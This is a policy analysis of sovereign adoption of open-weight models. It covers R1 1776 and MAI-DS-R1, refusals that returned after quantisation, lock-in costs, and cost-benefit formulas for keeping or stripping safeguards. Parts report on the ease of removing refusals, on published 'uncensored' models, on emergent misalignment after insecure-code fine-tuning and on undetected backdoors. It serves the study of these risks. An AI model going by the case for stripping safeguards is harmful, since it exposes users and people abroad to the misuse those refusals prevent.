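Perplexity, an American AI search company, published R1 1776 in February 2025. Its team said it could not use R1's reasoning "without first mitigating its bias and censorship", according to eWeek. Microsoft followed in April with MAI-DS-R1, which was meant to answer political questions blocked in R1 and to produce less harmful content. Both companies trained R1 further and published the resulting weights.

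| | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training material | 40,000 multilingual prompts on about 300 censored subjects | About 350,000 multilingual examples on subjects with reported biases, plus 110,000 safety examples |
| Political test | Over 1,000 multilingual examples, scored by people and by language models | 3,300 prompts in 11 languages, 99.3 percent answered |
| Harmful requests | No test reported | 320 requests, with less harmful output than R1 or R1 1776 |
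| General ability | On a par with R1 | On a par with R1, slightly better than R1 1776 |

The figures for Perplexity's training material come from The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, and Perplexity's test results come from its *R1 1776* download page. The Microsoft column comes from Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* page.

MAI-DS-R1 is the better evidence that an adopter can change political refusals and misuse refusals separately. Microsoft reduced the former and strengthened the latter in the same model, using different training examples for each. About a quarter of the examples were for safety. On Microsoft's test, the model answered 99.3 percent of the 3,300 prompts, the same rate as R1 1776, and left roughly 23 unanswered.

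Perplexity's results do not show whether R1 1776 still refuses dangerous requests as often as R1 did. Microsoft's comparison doesn't either, because it shows that MAI-DS-R1 did better than both R1 and R1 1776, but not which of those two did better. An adopter that chose R1 1776 to get rid of Beijing's political rules would have to run its own misuse tests to find out.

The two companies also disagree about whether the training affected general ability. Perplexity reports that its training had no impact on core reasoning, while Microsoft found that R1 1776 had become significantly worse at a set of mathematics problems in Chinese. Both can be right if Perplexity's benchmarks contained little Chinese mathematics. Microsoft was testing a competitor's model against its own, but the result is plausible, and a team checking only English scores would miss this kind of loss.

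Perplexity's main political score measures how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised reply. Microsoft's measures whether answers were relevant to the question, and the company warns that its model may retain biases from R1. Neither score measures whether the new answers are true, so a fluent, relevant answer about Xinjiang could still repeat an official account.

*R1dacted* independently tested R1 1776 by sending all 10,030 of its prompts through Perplexity's API, and the model censored none. This test was far larger than either company's, and it is strong evidence that the training worked for the version tested.

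Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1 has better-documented safeguards than R1 1776, but it is harder to use and does not seem to have attracted many users. Hugging Face has shown 284 monthly downloads for MAI-DS-R1 and 57,030 for R1 1776. According to the *MAI DS R1* page on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies hosting models, no provider had offered Microsoft's version there since 12 December 2025. An adopter that still wanted it would have to run all 671 billion parameters itself. At two bytes each, they take up about 1,340 gigabytes and need 17 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

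### Refusals that came back after compression

Adopters often compress a model by *quantisation*, which stores each weight less precisely. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 70 gigabytes at 8 bits, so the compressed version can fit on one large processor instead of two. Developers usually expect quantisation to reduce quality slightly but not to change the model's behaviour otherwise.

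Rager and colleagues found a much bigger change in the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. At full precision, the model discussed all the political subjects they had identified. The 8-bit version refused ten groups of topics and answered a question about Tiananmen Square with an apology. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had tested the full-precision version during development but was running the 8-bit version for customers. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. *R1dacted* found no censorship through the same API, but it may have tested the model after the fix or used the larger version.

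The paper does not establish why the refusals returned. One plausible explanation is that Perplexity's training changed each weight only slightly, and rounding cancelled enough of those changes to bring back the old behaviour. If so, rounding could also undo a safeguard that an adopter has added.

The remedy is to test the exact files that will go into service. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2, choosing the 8-bit version because Z.ai appears to serve that one, and checked that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores. A ministry that compresses its model to fit cheaper hardware would need to repeat its political and misuse tests afterwards, even if a contractor had already tested the original.

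### Public projects and political behaviour

Private companies made both modified versions of R1. The best-known public project with a similar aim, Taiwan's TAIDE, started from Llama, so its developers had no Chinese political training to remove. They changed the model's cultural behaviour by training it on Taiwanese material in traditional characters. The Taiwanese government began the project in 2023, partly because officials worried that people would come to rely on Chinese chatbots that repeat Beijing's positions.

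Singapore's SEA-LION poses a more difficult problem, because several of its versions are built on Qwen. A model can do well on AI Singapore's tests of regional languages and culture and still describe the South China Sea the way Beijing does. Vietnam, the Philippines and Malaysia all have claims there that conflict with China's, so an agency in any of them that adopts a Qwen-based SEA-LION should ask the model about the dispute in the country's own language, Chinese and English.

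A government could also use further training to add its own political rules, with the same techniques Perplexity used to remove the Chinese government's restrictions. The MIT licence allows both.

### Safeguards lost by accident

Nvidia's guardrail clause was so risky for adopters because further training can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that further training on harmless data could degrade a model's safety training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites this result. Training adjusts the weights to make the new examples more likely. If none of those examples involves refusing anything, nothing in the process preserves the model's tendency to refuse, and some adjustments may undo it.

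Later work has made the effect of fine-tuning on safety look less predictable. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that safety scores varied surprisingly after seemingly unimportant changes to the training set-up. A good result for one version of a national model is therefore weak evidence about the next, even if the team trains both on nearly the same data.

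The damage can also reach subjects far from the training data. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, after being trained to write code with undisclosed security flaws, gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time to selected questions unrelated to code. A national project would not choose such data, so the figure does not show how much damage training on newspapers and statutes would do. The result does suggest that a team should test more than the subjects it trained on.

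Suppliers do most refusal training when they turn a model into an assistant. A team that adds a language to a version published before that stage has few refusals to lose and must add its own. A team that starts from the finished assistant may keep the refusals in English but find them unreliable in the new language. For some SEA-LION versions, AI Singapore leaves users to add refusals themselves.

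Microsoft's approach is a partial remedy. The company trained the model on safety examples along with the political ones, so that it would keep refusing dangerous requests while it learned to answer other questions. A language team could do the same with examples in its own language. It would then need to compare the model before and after training, on harmful requests and on legitimate ones that merely sound dangerous, such as translating testimony from a murder trial.

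A small test can miss rare failures. If a model fails none of *n* representative questions, its true failure rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. Microsoft's 3,300 political prompts average 300 for each of 11 languages, so even with a perfect score in one language, the true failure rate there could be as high as about 1 percent.

### How many stripped models are public

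Many developers deliberately weaken safeguards and publish the resulting models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracked 3,471 original repositories of such models and another 8,164 that redistribute them. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the activity. Because so many copies exist, deleting an original would often have as little effect as Runway's deletion of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

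These totals count repositories, not users, and several repositories can hold the same model in different sizes or formats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards themselves. Using a version with the safeguards already removed takes less skill.

The label "uncensored" can also mislead a legitimate adopter. Perplexity uses it for a model that discusses Tiananmen Square, while much of the activity in the 2026 count involves removing guardrails against harmful behaviour. A ministry that wants a Chinese model without Chinese political rules could easily download one that will also help with a cyberattack, and testing the model with questions about Taiwan would not reveal this.

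## How exposed adopters are: the cases compared

R1's political refusals affected adopters from the day they downloaded it. In most of the other cases, problems began later, when a company or government changed its policy. The table sorts the main cases by the five channels of exposure. The last column shows how long adopters took to work around the change or, where they could only wait, how long they waited.

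| Channel | Case | What changed | Existing copies | What adopters did | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of the version held | Stability AI, 2025 | Use policy banned explicit images | Still ran, with fewer permitted uses | Civitai took the models out of its generator | Done the day before the ban began |
| Next version | Elasticsearch, Terraform, Redis | Stricter licences | Still ran, without later fixes | Most users stayed, competitors forked | 8 to 68 days to launch a fork |
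| Next version | Meta's flagship, 2026 | Closed in April | Unaffected | Waited or changed supplier | 4 months for a small model, 6 for a large one |
| Next version | SEA-LION, 2025–26 | Nothing forced a change | Unaffected | AI Singapore chose new base models | 3 to 4 months between versions |
| Hosting | Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2024 | Runway deleted its page | Unaffected | Switched to a mirror | About 9 days at most |
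| Hosting | Gemma 3 on Google's API, 2026 | The hosted service stopped | Downloaded weights unaffected | Had to change model or host | No warning, by one user's account |
| Supplier's government | Huawei, 2019 | US order cut off Google's services | Approved phones kept working | Built HarmonyOS | Over 5 years |
| Supplier's government | Anthropic's models, 2026 | US export order | Customers had no copies | Waited or used other models | 19 days |
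| Supplier's government | China's draft catalogue, 2026 | Proposed licences for the largest models | Unaffected | Nothing to respond to yet | Still a draft |
| Trained-in behaviour | DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Nothing, the refusals came with the weights | Affected from the start | Perplexity and Microsoft retrained it | About 1 and 3 months |

Nobody in the table stopped a downloaded model from running. Stability AI came closest, because its new policy made some uses of existing copies a breach of the licence. The people who lost a working AI service overnight were renting it from Google or Anthropic.

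Adopters recovered quickly where they already had a substitute: a mirror site, a compatible fork or a rival base model. Huawei did not, because it had Android's code but no substitute for the Play Store.

None of the national projects was forced to replace a base model quickly, so the record doesn't show how a forced switch would go. AI Singapore and Taiwan's TAIDE team changed suppliers when it suited them, with experienced staff and tests ready, so their speed is closer to a best case than to what a ministry new to this work should expect.

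### Forking code and forking a model

The OpenTofu and Valkey forks needed readable code and companies willing to pay engineers, so they may not show that a government could carry on without its supplier. Newcomers to OpenTofu could find the lines responsible for a fault, fix them and publish the fix. A fork can even replace the original. Foster gives the example of XFree86, whose creator moved it to an awkward licence in 2004. The companies and developers who used it backed a fork, X.org, and the original project died.

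A team that forks a model gets weights rather than readable code, and doesn't get the data or training recipe used to produce them. Outsiders have published many improved versions of models on Hugging Face, but improvements to weights don't accumulate the way bug fixes to software do. If one team improves a model's Greek and another improves its Tamil, the results are two separate copies of the model, and an attempt to combine them may fail.

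The difference is largest in keeping up with new releases. A few dozen regular contributors were enough to keep OpenTofu going. For frontier models, *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites estimates that the cost of the final training run has grown 3.5 times a year since 2020. It also cites a more hopeful estimate that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, matching today's models in two years' time would take an eighth of the computing. A country that forks a model therefore can't stay level with the leaders, but it can follow at a distance that depends on how much it spends. It can also train its frozen copy on the answers of newer open models, as DeepSeek did when it trained Llama 3.3 on R1's answers.

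A frozen copy of a model has a security advantage over old software. Competitors that lost HashiCorp's security patches had to write their own or run programs with known holes. A weights file in today's usual formats contains only numbers, not a program, so it has no holes of that kind. The program that loads the weights does need patches, but others usually maintain it as open source, so the model's supplier can't withhold the patches.

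Attackers still find new jailbreaks and new ways to hide instructions in documents the model reads. The frozen copy doesn't change in response to these attacks, though the ministry can put filters around it. The copy also lacks information about laws passed since its training, unless someone supplies the text with each question or trains it further.

Running an open model also takes work. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 24 percent named maintenance and updates as a challenge and 23 percent named deployment, hosting or scaling. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Developers who had given up on open models mostly cited operational problems like these. Expecting "few security patches" is therefore right for the weights but too optimistic for the service built on them.

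### Is a rival model easy to substitute?

A database is hard to leave because it holds the organisation's records and many other programs rely on its own query language. A model doesn't hold a ministry's records in that way, and applications exchange text with it, so they can often switch to a different model with some new instructions and a round of testing.

The ministry's own training is harder to move to a newer base model. Developers often do such training with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a base model whose own weights stay fixed. *Heirloom* (2026), which studies personal adapters on phones, describes an adapter with 17.4 million parameters, about 1 percent as many as the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model it attaches to. The newer base model has fewer layers, three-quarters of which are of a different kind, and a differently numbered vocabulary, so the old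 adapter doesn't fit it.

Even a smaller update to the base model can make existing adapters work less well. *ReLoRA* (2026) attached adapters trained on Llama 3.1 8B to updated versions of the same model, and every combination did worse than the original pairing. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) proposes a way to move adapters between Qwen, Llama and Gemma without the original data or any retraining. If that worked for whole languages, switching would take much less work. But teams such as Krikri's changed far more of the model than an adapter holds, including the vocabulary.

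On balance, the claim about databases holds. A rival model is easier to substitute than an unrelated database, but harder than a compatible fork such as Valkey, because switching to the fork required no retraining.

### A simple estimate

Suppose a supplier stops publishing new versions that a ministry can use. Each month its frozen copy falls further short of what newer models could do for it. Let *g* be the amount by which the monthly shortfall grows each month. After *t* months the ministry is losing *gt* a month. If it installs a replacement at month *T*, the losses form a triangle with base *T* and height *gT*, so they add up to *gT*²/2. Adding the switching cost *S* and multiplying by *p*, the yearly chance of a cut-off, gives:

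Expected yearly loss = *p* × (*gT*²/2 + *S*)

Take *g* = $0.1 million, *S* = $3 million and *p* = 0.2:

- Replacement after 12 months: 0.2 × (7.2 + 3) = $2.04 million
- Replacement after 3 months: 0.2 × (0.45 + 3) = $0.69 million

The difference is $1.35 million a year. A ministry should be willing to spend up to that much to be able to move quickly, for instance by keeping its tests and training text in order and trying them on a second base model. With these figures, waiting costs more than switching once *T* passes √(2*S*/*g*), or about 7.7 months.

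The value of *S* is reasonable, since Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of fine-tuning an open model for a national language or a priority field in the single-digit millions of dollars. But the formula probably overstates the loss for a ministry that updates its model regularly, because the ministry would have to repeat much of the training even if it stayed with the same supplier. And a ministry that upgrades only once a year would have been running an old model for most of the year anyway.

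The value of *p* is much harder to defend. Meta has closed its flagship once in the nearly three and a half years since Llama 2, or about 0.3 times a year, but one event is a poor basis for a rate. Predictions about China vary. *Let's make China work for us, securely* (2026), an opinion piece first published by the Hindustan Times, told Indian readers in July to prepare for Beijing to curtail access to the leading models, possibly within 18 months. Webster noted in Tech Policy Press that Xi Jinping's speech that month encouraged open source but also demanded "security and controllability", and he thought the government had not decided how to balance them.

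The draft catalogue that followed would mainly cover very large models. A value of 0.2 therefore looks high for a ministry that builds on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, but may be low for one that needs the next flagship Kimi model.

### How fast a frozen copy falls behind

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single capability score. DeepSeek's R1 update of May 2025 scored 142.2, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released the following April, scored 151.6. A ministry that stayed on the older model would have fallen 9.4 points behind in under 11 months, or nearly 0.9 points a month. The 9.4-point gap is a little larger than the improvement from OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The scores are uncertain by several points, so the monthly rate is rough.

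Open models have stayed fairly close to the closed frontier as it moved. Epoch AI estimated the average lag at three months in an earlier analysis and four months for the first part of 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports a similar lag this winter on a different index. The best open model on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. For the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, the lag was 177 days.

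The formula assumes that the replacement is as good as the model the ministry lost, so it leaves out the cost of moving to a weaker one. Amazon Ergo is 84 days, or about 2.8 months, behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. At the assumed *g*, that gap costs roughly $0.28 million a month, or $3.3 million over a year, slightly more than the switching cost. Adopters of small models would probably lose much less, because they have more alternatives of similar quality.

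The lag depends a good deal on what is measured. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train towards public questions, deliberately or by accident, which may explain the difference. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for reasoning about furniture assembly, where scores rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months. A frozen model would fall behind quickly at a task like that, but much less at translation between two well-covered languages, where older models were already good.

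Putting a money value on capability is the least certain step. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Perplexity did build a product on R1, so "nobody" is an exaggeration, but the change is real. A ministry lost little by falling a year behind when models mostly wrote summaries, but it would lose far more if its programmers relied on a model every day. If *g* is $0.5 million instead of $0.1 million, the expected yearly loss rises to $7.8 million for replacement after 12 months, but only to $1.05 million for replacement after three.

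### When a rented service stops

A ministry that rents access through an API has no frozen copy, so it loses the whole service at once. If the service is worth *V* a month, the loss over *T* months is *VT* instead of *gT*²/2. With *V* = $2 million, and *S* and *p* as before:

| Expected yearly loss | Replaced after 3 months | Replaced after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | $0.69 million | $2.04 million |
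| Rented service | $1.8 million | $5.4 million |

The American order against Anthropic cut off customers who reached the models through large cloud platforms at the same time as everyone else, because it bound the model's supplier, whichever platform it used. Woodward and Rogoyski add that a legally required withdrawal usually leaves customers with no contractual remedy. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for the more specialised model, so some users could regain access before others. At $2 million a month, a 19-day outage would cost a ministry about $1.25 million.

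A well-prepared renter can have a much lower expected loss than the table shows. If it has not trained the model itself, it has little work to repeat. If it can bring in a tested substitute in two weeks for $0.5 million, its expected yearly loss is 0.2 × (2 × 0.5 + 0.5) = $0.3 million, less than half the figure for a frozen copy that takes three months to replace.

That calculation requires a good enough substitute, and for some jobs the open models are not good enough. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American test in which Kimi K3 got through an entire simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. The testers had turned off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have had all of that ability. Still, a cyber-defence agency that fell back on K3 would notice the loss of capability.

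### A Chinese model at home or an American one by API

The July opinion piece about India says that the cheaper Chinese option might be the more sovereign one, because Chinese weights on Indian servers have the usual advantages of a downloaded model over a rented one. It compares the Chinese developer to the author of a textbook read in another country.

CFG, a Brussels think tank, takes the opposite view. Its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* says that uncritical adoption of Chinese open weights "simply substitutes one dependency for another". It points out that much of the value now lies in the tools and services around a model, which the weights don't include. European organisations would have to build these themselves, with engineers they already struggle to keep, or buy them.

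The two sides disagree less about the facts than it seems. The Indian piece accepts that China could restrict future models and that India would still depend on American chip designs. CFG accepts that local hosting keeps sensitive data out of foreign hands. The Indian piece compares Chinese weights with an American API, while CFG compares them with a European industry that doesn't yet exist at the same level.

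For a model already running domestically, the Indian argument is better supported, because no case in the comparison contradicts it. However, it understates the risk from what is in the weights. In the tests it reports, Chinese models gave apparently uncensored answers when other companies hosted them and censored answers when called directly through the Chinese hosts. But Rager and colleagues found political refusals inside DeepSeek's weights, so changing the host is not enough to remove censorship. Hidden triggers, which make a model misbehave only in certain conditions, are not specific to open weights, as the piece correctly says, but a ministry still has to deal with them. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which describes an attempt to build a fully open search system, notes that a model can pass every test after retraining and still contain a backdoor nobody thought to test for.

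CFG has the stronger case on the next version. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) explains why by comparing Chinese models with Chinese telecom equipment. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion to build a national network. Ethiopia got the network but had to split the follow-on contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some bargaining power. The United States set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from its rural networks, but approved costs grew to $4.98 billion and the work is still unfinished.

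Sharma thinks dependence on Chinese models is still shallow, because a ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter (a *T* of three months in the estimate) is still free to choose its supplier. The danger is that *T* and *S* rise as engineers specialise in one model family and more tools and derivative models are built on it. Suppliers have reasons to encourage this. DeepSeek released a model in August 2025 in a number format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had its latest model running on the day it came out this spring. Moving a Chinese model to American chips still takes only days, so the lock-in is weak so far.

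A country that adopts a foreign model and foreign chips as a package can be exposed to foreign pressure even if it has downloaded the model's weights. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure.

Avoiding the dependence can also be expensive. CFG says that models from Mistral, Europe's leading developer, trail the American and Chinese leaders by 6 to 12 months and cost more per token. At the assumed *g*, staying six months behind costs $0.6 million a month, or $7.2 million a year, several times the expected loss from a cut-off. A government would bear that cost every year to avoid a cut-off that might never happen. That can make sense for military uses, or where the older model does the job just as well and *g* is close to zero, but it makes little sense as a rule for every public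 service.

### Remedies for each channel

| Channel | Archived copy | Several base models | Shared training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of the version held | No help, the licence covers the copy too | Allows a move to better terms | Partners write the terms |
| Next version | No help | Shortens the replacement time | Works while the partners keep paying |
| Hosting | Solves it, given machines to run the copy | Helps if one host drops one model | Solves it, given machines |
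| Supplier's government | Keeps the present version running | Helps if suppliers are in different countries | Leaves the dependence on chips |
| Trained-in behaviour | Preserves the flaws | Makes some flaws easier to notice | Lets partners inspect and change the data |

**Archived copies** are so cheap that every adopter should have them, including copies of rival models it doesn't use yet. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on a single hard disk. Each archive should also include the licence, the tokenizer and the software that runs the model. Running a very large model costs far more. Moonshot recommends a cluster of at least 64 processors for K3, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic computing for sensitive government work would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. A ministry with modest machines would be better off archiving a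 model it can run.

By the estimate's figures, using **several base models** gives the best return, because it reduces *T*. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably under different governments, plus an open-weight fallback and regular practice at switching. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) says that every sophisticated operator of infrastructure avoids relying on a single supplier. Instead of running two complete services, a ministry could run its tests on each promising new release and train a small trial version once or twice a year.

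Having two American suppliers doesn't protect a ministry against an American rule, and having one Chinese and one American supplier may still leave it dependent on Nvidia chips. Models from different countries do help a ministry detect trained-in behaviour, since it can ask each the same question and look into the disagreements, but this won't reveal mistakes that all the models share.

Woodward and Rogoyski also want governments to negotiate guarantees of access, with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exceptions for allies. These guarantees would help most with rented models. Their example of satellite navigation suggests that such guarantees have limits. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service, and Europe paid for Galileo despite decades of alliance with the United States.

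**Shared training** reduces dependence the most, since the partners hold the data and recipe as well as the weights. At the rental price used earlier for Korean processors, the main training run for Switzerland's Apertus would cost about $40 million. Split among ten countries, that is $4 million each, excluding staff, data and trial runs, which is not much more than the estimated cost of switching base models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* points out that builders who train from scratch and publish their weights also add to the supply for everyone else, as AI Singapore's use of Apertus shows.

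Replacing a shared model would be difficult because ten governments would have to agree on languages, data and a budget each time it became outdated, while Alibaba or Google can decide alone. A shared model would probably trail the best open ones most of the time. It could still serve as a fallback while a ministry looked for a better base, and the partners could afford to replace it every couple of years because computing costs for a given level of performance keep falling.

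## Whether exposure leads adopters to keep or strip safeguards

A ministry that archives the weights and can switch to a second base model has less to fear from its supplier. It also has less reason to care whether the supplier approves of its derivative model, including whether that model still refuses to help with cyberattacks. Preparing for a cut-off could therefore weaken safeguards as a side effect.

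### Keep, replace or strip

An adopter can keep the supplier's safeguards, replace them with its own, or strip them without adding new ones. To replace them, a court translation service might retrain the model so that it no longer refuses to translate testimony about a murder, then add a filter that blocks requests for help committing one.

Compared with keeping the safeguards, stripping pays when

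*G* > *C* + *qF* + *H*

- *G* is the added usefulness of a model that refuses less.
- *C* is the cost of changing the model and retesting it.
- *q* is the chance that the supplier finds out and reacts, for instance by ending the licence.
- *F* is the value of the future access the adopter would then lose.
- *H* is the harm and liability borne at home.

If *G* = 4, *C* = 1, *q* = 0.1, *F* = 20 and *H* = 2, with everything except *q* in millions of dollars, the right-hand side is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, so the adopter keeps the safeguards. The adopter could hedge against dependence by training its own engineers and testing a second base model. If that cut *C* to 0.5 and *F* to 5, the right-hand side would fall to 0.5 + 0.5 + 2 = 3, and the adopter would strip the safeguards.

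Most of the change comes from *F*. If only *C* fell, the total would be 4.5 and the adopter would still keep the safeguards. If only *F* fell, the total would be 3.5 and the adopter would strip them. A large drop in *F* is realistic. On the earlier figures for a frozen copy, a cut-off costs a ministry $10.2 million if installing a replacement takes 12 months and $3.45 million if it takes three.

Stripping safeguards must also gain the adopter more than replacing them with local ones. Suppose local safeguards cost 0.7, give up 0.5 of the added usefulness, and reduce *H* from 2 to 0.5. The hedged adopter gains 4 − 3 = 1 by stripping and 3.5 − (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.3 by replacing. Replacing is better here because the domestic harm it prevents (1.5) is greater than the money spent and usefulness lost (1.2).

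An adopter's incentive to remove a refusal also depends on what the model refuses to do. A foreign ministry gains a lot from a model that will discuss Tiananmen Square but almost nothing from one that will explain how to make a nerve agent, so it has good reason to remove the first refusal and keep the second.

### Irrevocable licences and harm abroad

Under Apache 2.0, an adopter that removes refusals does not breach the licence, so the supplier can't terminate it. The supplier could still deny the adopter engineering help or early access to unreleased models. But if it releases its next model publicly, it can't easily withhold that model from one adopter. An irrevocable licence therefore lowers *q* towards zero. In the first example, setting *q* to 0 reduces the right-hand side from 5 to 3, and the adopter strips the safeguards even without hedging. The break-even value of *q* is 0.05.

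Even a revocable licence may not raise *q* much. Henderson and Lemley found that, by early 2025, no model maker had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce its terms. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's models, which the Chinese military allegedly used although the licence forbade it.

*H* leaves out harm in other countries because a government answers mainly to its own voters and courts. But anyone abroad can download a stripped model once its weights are published. If this causes foreign harm of 3, the total loss from stripping the hedged adopter's model is 6, which exceeds the gain of 4. The adopter counts only its own loss of 3, so it strips the model anyway. This omission matters for national models because most language-model projects in the Sovereign AI Index publish their weights or plan to. Some foreign harm can also hurt the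 adopter through lawsuits or diplomatic pressure, which would affect a company with customers abroad sooner than a ministry.

### Does dependence discipline adopters?

One view is that a supplier's power over adopters protects its safeguards. This works only if the supplier can notice when an adopter has stripped the safeguards from a model and is willing to react. The reaction must also deprive the adopter of something it values, and the adopter must expect all this in advance.

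A ministry that runs a private copy avoids detection because Meta can't see how the copy behaves. If the ministry published a derivative, Meta could download and test it, but the enforcement record suggests Meta probably wouldn't sue. The ministry also loses little if Meta's next model is open to all.

Civitai is the best example of exposure leading an adopter to comply. It openly offered Stability AI's models in its image generator, so Stability could easily check what it allowed, and it changed its service the day before the new ban on explicit images took effect. But Civitai is a business with a public website, and it was asked only to follow a rule about use, not to preserve refusals trained into the weights.

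Dependence probably gives adopters that rent a model a much stronger reason to keep its safeguards. The provider can see their requests and close their accounts, so *q* is higher, and *F* includes the service they use today.

Deterrence is hard to observe because a ministry that kept its model's refusals for fear of Meta's response looks the same from outside as one that never wanted to remove them. Interviews with project teams could distinguish these motives, but the cases here are based on licences, releases and test results.

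### Do the skills gained by hedging make stripping cheap?

The opposite argument is that fear of dependence leads more adopters to strip safeguards. Governments that worry about being cut off from foreign models hire engineers and learn to retrain the models, and those engineers can then remove safeguards cheaply.

The evidence partly supports the first step. CNAS attributes the growth of training from scratch to fear of losing access, but AI Singapore seems to have changed base models mainly for quality and cost. Its team did build skills, data and tests that it could reuse when it changed suppliers.

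The argument is weakest on cost, because removing refusals takes little skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that fewer than 100 training examples can undo the effect of training methods meant to make open weights resist harmful changes. Most of *C* is therefore the cost of checking that the changed model still works. A skilled team can do this checking more cheaply, but it can also more cheaply build replacement safeguards, such as AI Singapore's SEA-Guard filters and Microsoft's safety training for R1.

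Hedging is thus more likely to encourage stripping by reducing *F* than by reducing *C*. A proper test would compare projects with one supplier to projects with several, asking each model the same misuse questions before and after the team trains it. The cases do not include this comparison.

### Does distrust spread?

Political refusals could also make adopters distrust all refusals. An adopter that discovers Beijing's rules in a Chinese model might come to see every safeguard in it as foreign control, and remove the ones against weapons and cyberattacks too.

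Adopters clearly distrust political refusals, as Perplexity's retraining of R1 shows. It is doubtful that this distrust extends to refusals of harmful requests. Microsoft's version of R1 shows that a team can treat the two kinds of refusal separately. Perplexity's version was not tested for misuse, so it is not evidence either way.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* found that people outside government who publish models with safeguards removed seem to choose base models for their wide availability, not their origin. This is evidence against distrust as their main motive, though ministries' motives may differ from hobbyists'. The argument that distrust leads governments to remove safeguards would be much stronger if a government had removed misuse refusals from a Chinese model and kept them in a comparable American one, but none of the cases shows this.

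### Safeguards that nobody decided to remove

Further training can weaken a model's refusals by accident, whereas all three arguments are about deliberate stripping. Özcan and colleagues warn that standard evaluations often miss this change. A team that trains a model on a new language therefore has to pay for safety examples and extra tests to keep the safeguards.

Call this cost *K*. Even an adopter that gains nothing from weaker refusals will let them lapse when

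*K* > *qF* + *H*

With *K* = 1, *q* = 0.1 and *H* = 0.3, an adopter for which *F* = 20 pays for the upkeep, because *qF* + *H* is 2.3, which is more than *K*. If hedging has reduced *F* to 5, *qF* + *H* is 0.8, which is less than *K*, and the adopter lets the refusals weaken.

Frequently changing base models also raises yearly upkeep, since the team has to repeat much of the work each time. A separate filter such as SEA-Guard avoids some of this repeated work, but a developer who downloads only the main model doesn't get the filter.

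Neglect of safeguards is probably a bigger risk in national projects than deliberate stripping. A small language team with a fixed budget will usually spend its last month improving the translations rather than working on safeguards.

### Two economic models of suppliers and adopters

Economic theory can help with the related question of how much work each side puts into a model before anyone uses it. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) describes a game between a "generalist" (here, the supplier) that builds a general-purpose model and one or more "specialists" (the adopters) that adapt it.

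The players move in this order:

1. They bargain over how to split the revenue. The supplier will get a share δ and the adopter the rest.
2. The supplier pays to bring the model to some level of performance.
3. The adopter pays to improve it further, and they divide the revenue.

In one illustration, the supplier and the adopter agree to split revenue 80–20. The supplier brings performance to 21 and the adopter raises it to 25. If revenue is also 25, the supplier gets 20 and the adopter gets 5, before costs.

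Suppose each player's cost is the square of its contribution multiplied by *c*₀ for the supplier and *c*₁ for the adopter. The supplier then contributes δ/(2*c*₀) and the adopter adds (1 − δ)/(2*c*₁). Each contributes in proportion to its share, so if one player takes everything, the other has no reason to contribute.

The main result is that sharing often benefits both sides, even when one has much higher costs. If the supplier's cost factor is 2 and the adopter's is 1, a supplier that could set the split alone would still take only two-thirds. With many adopters, each will contribute, free-ride by selling the model unchanged, or abstain.

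The game-theoretic model fits free weights badly. A supplier that publishes under Apache 2.0 gets no share of the adopter's revenue (δ = 0), so the formula predicts that it will invest nothing. Alibaba and Google publish AI models anyway because they can earn money elsewhere, for instance from cloud services. A ministry's public service may also bring in no revenue. The game-theoretic model includes performance but not safety.

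*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) adds safety and a regulator to the earlier model. The regulator moves first and sets a minimum level of safety for the supplier, the adopter or both. The players then bargain and invest in the same order as before.

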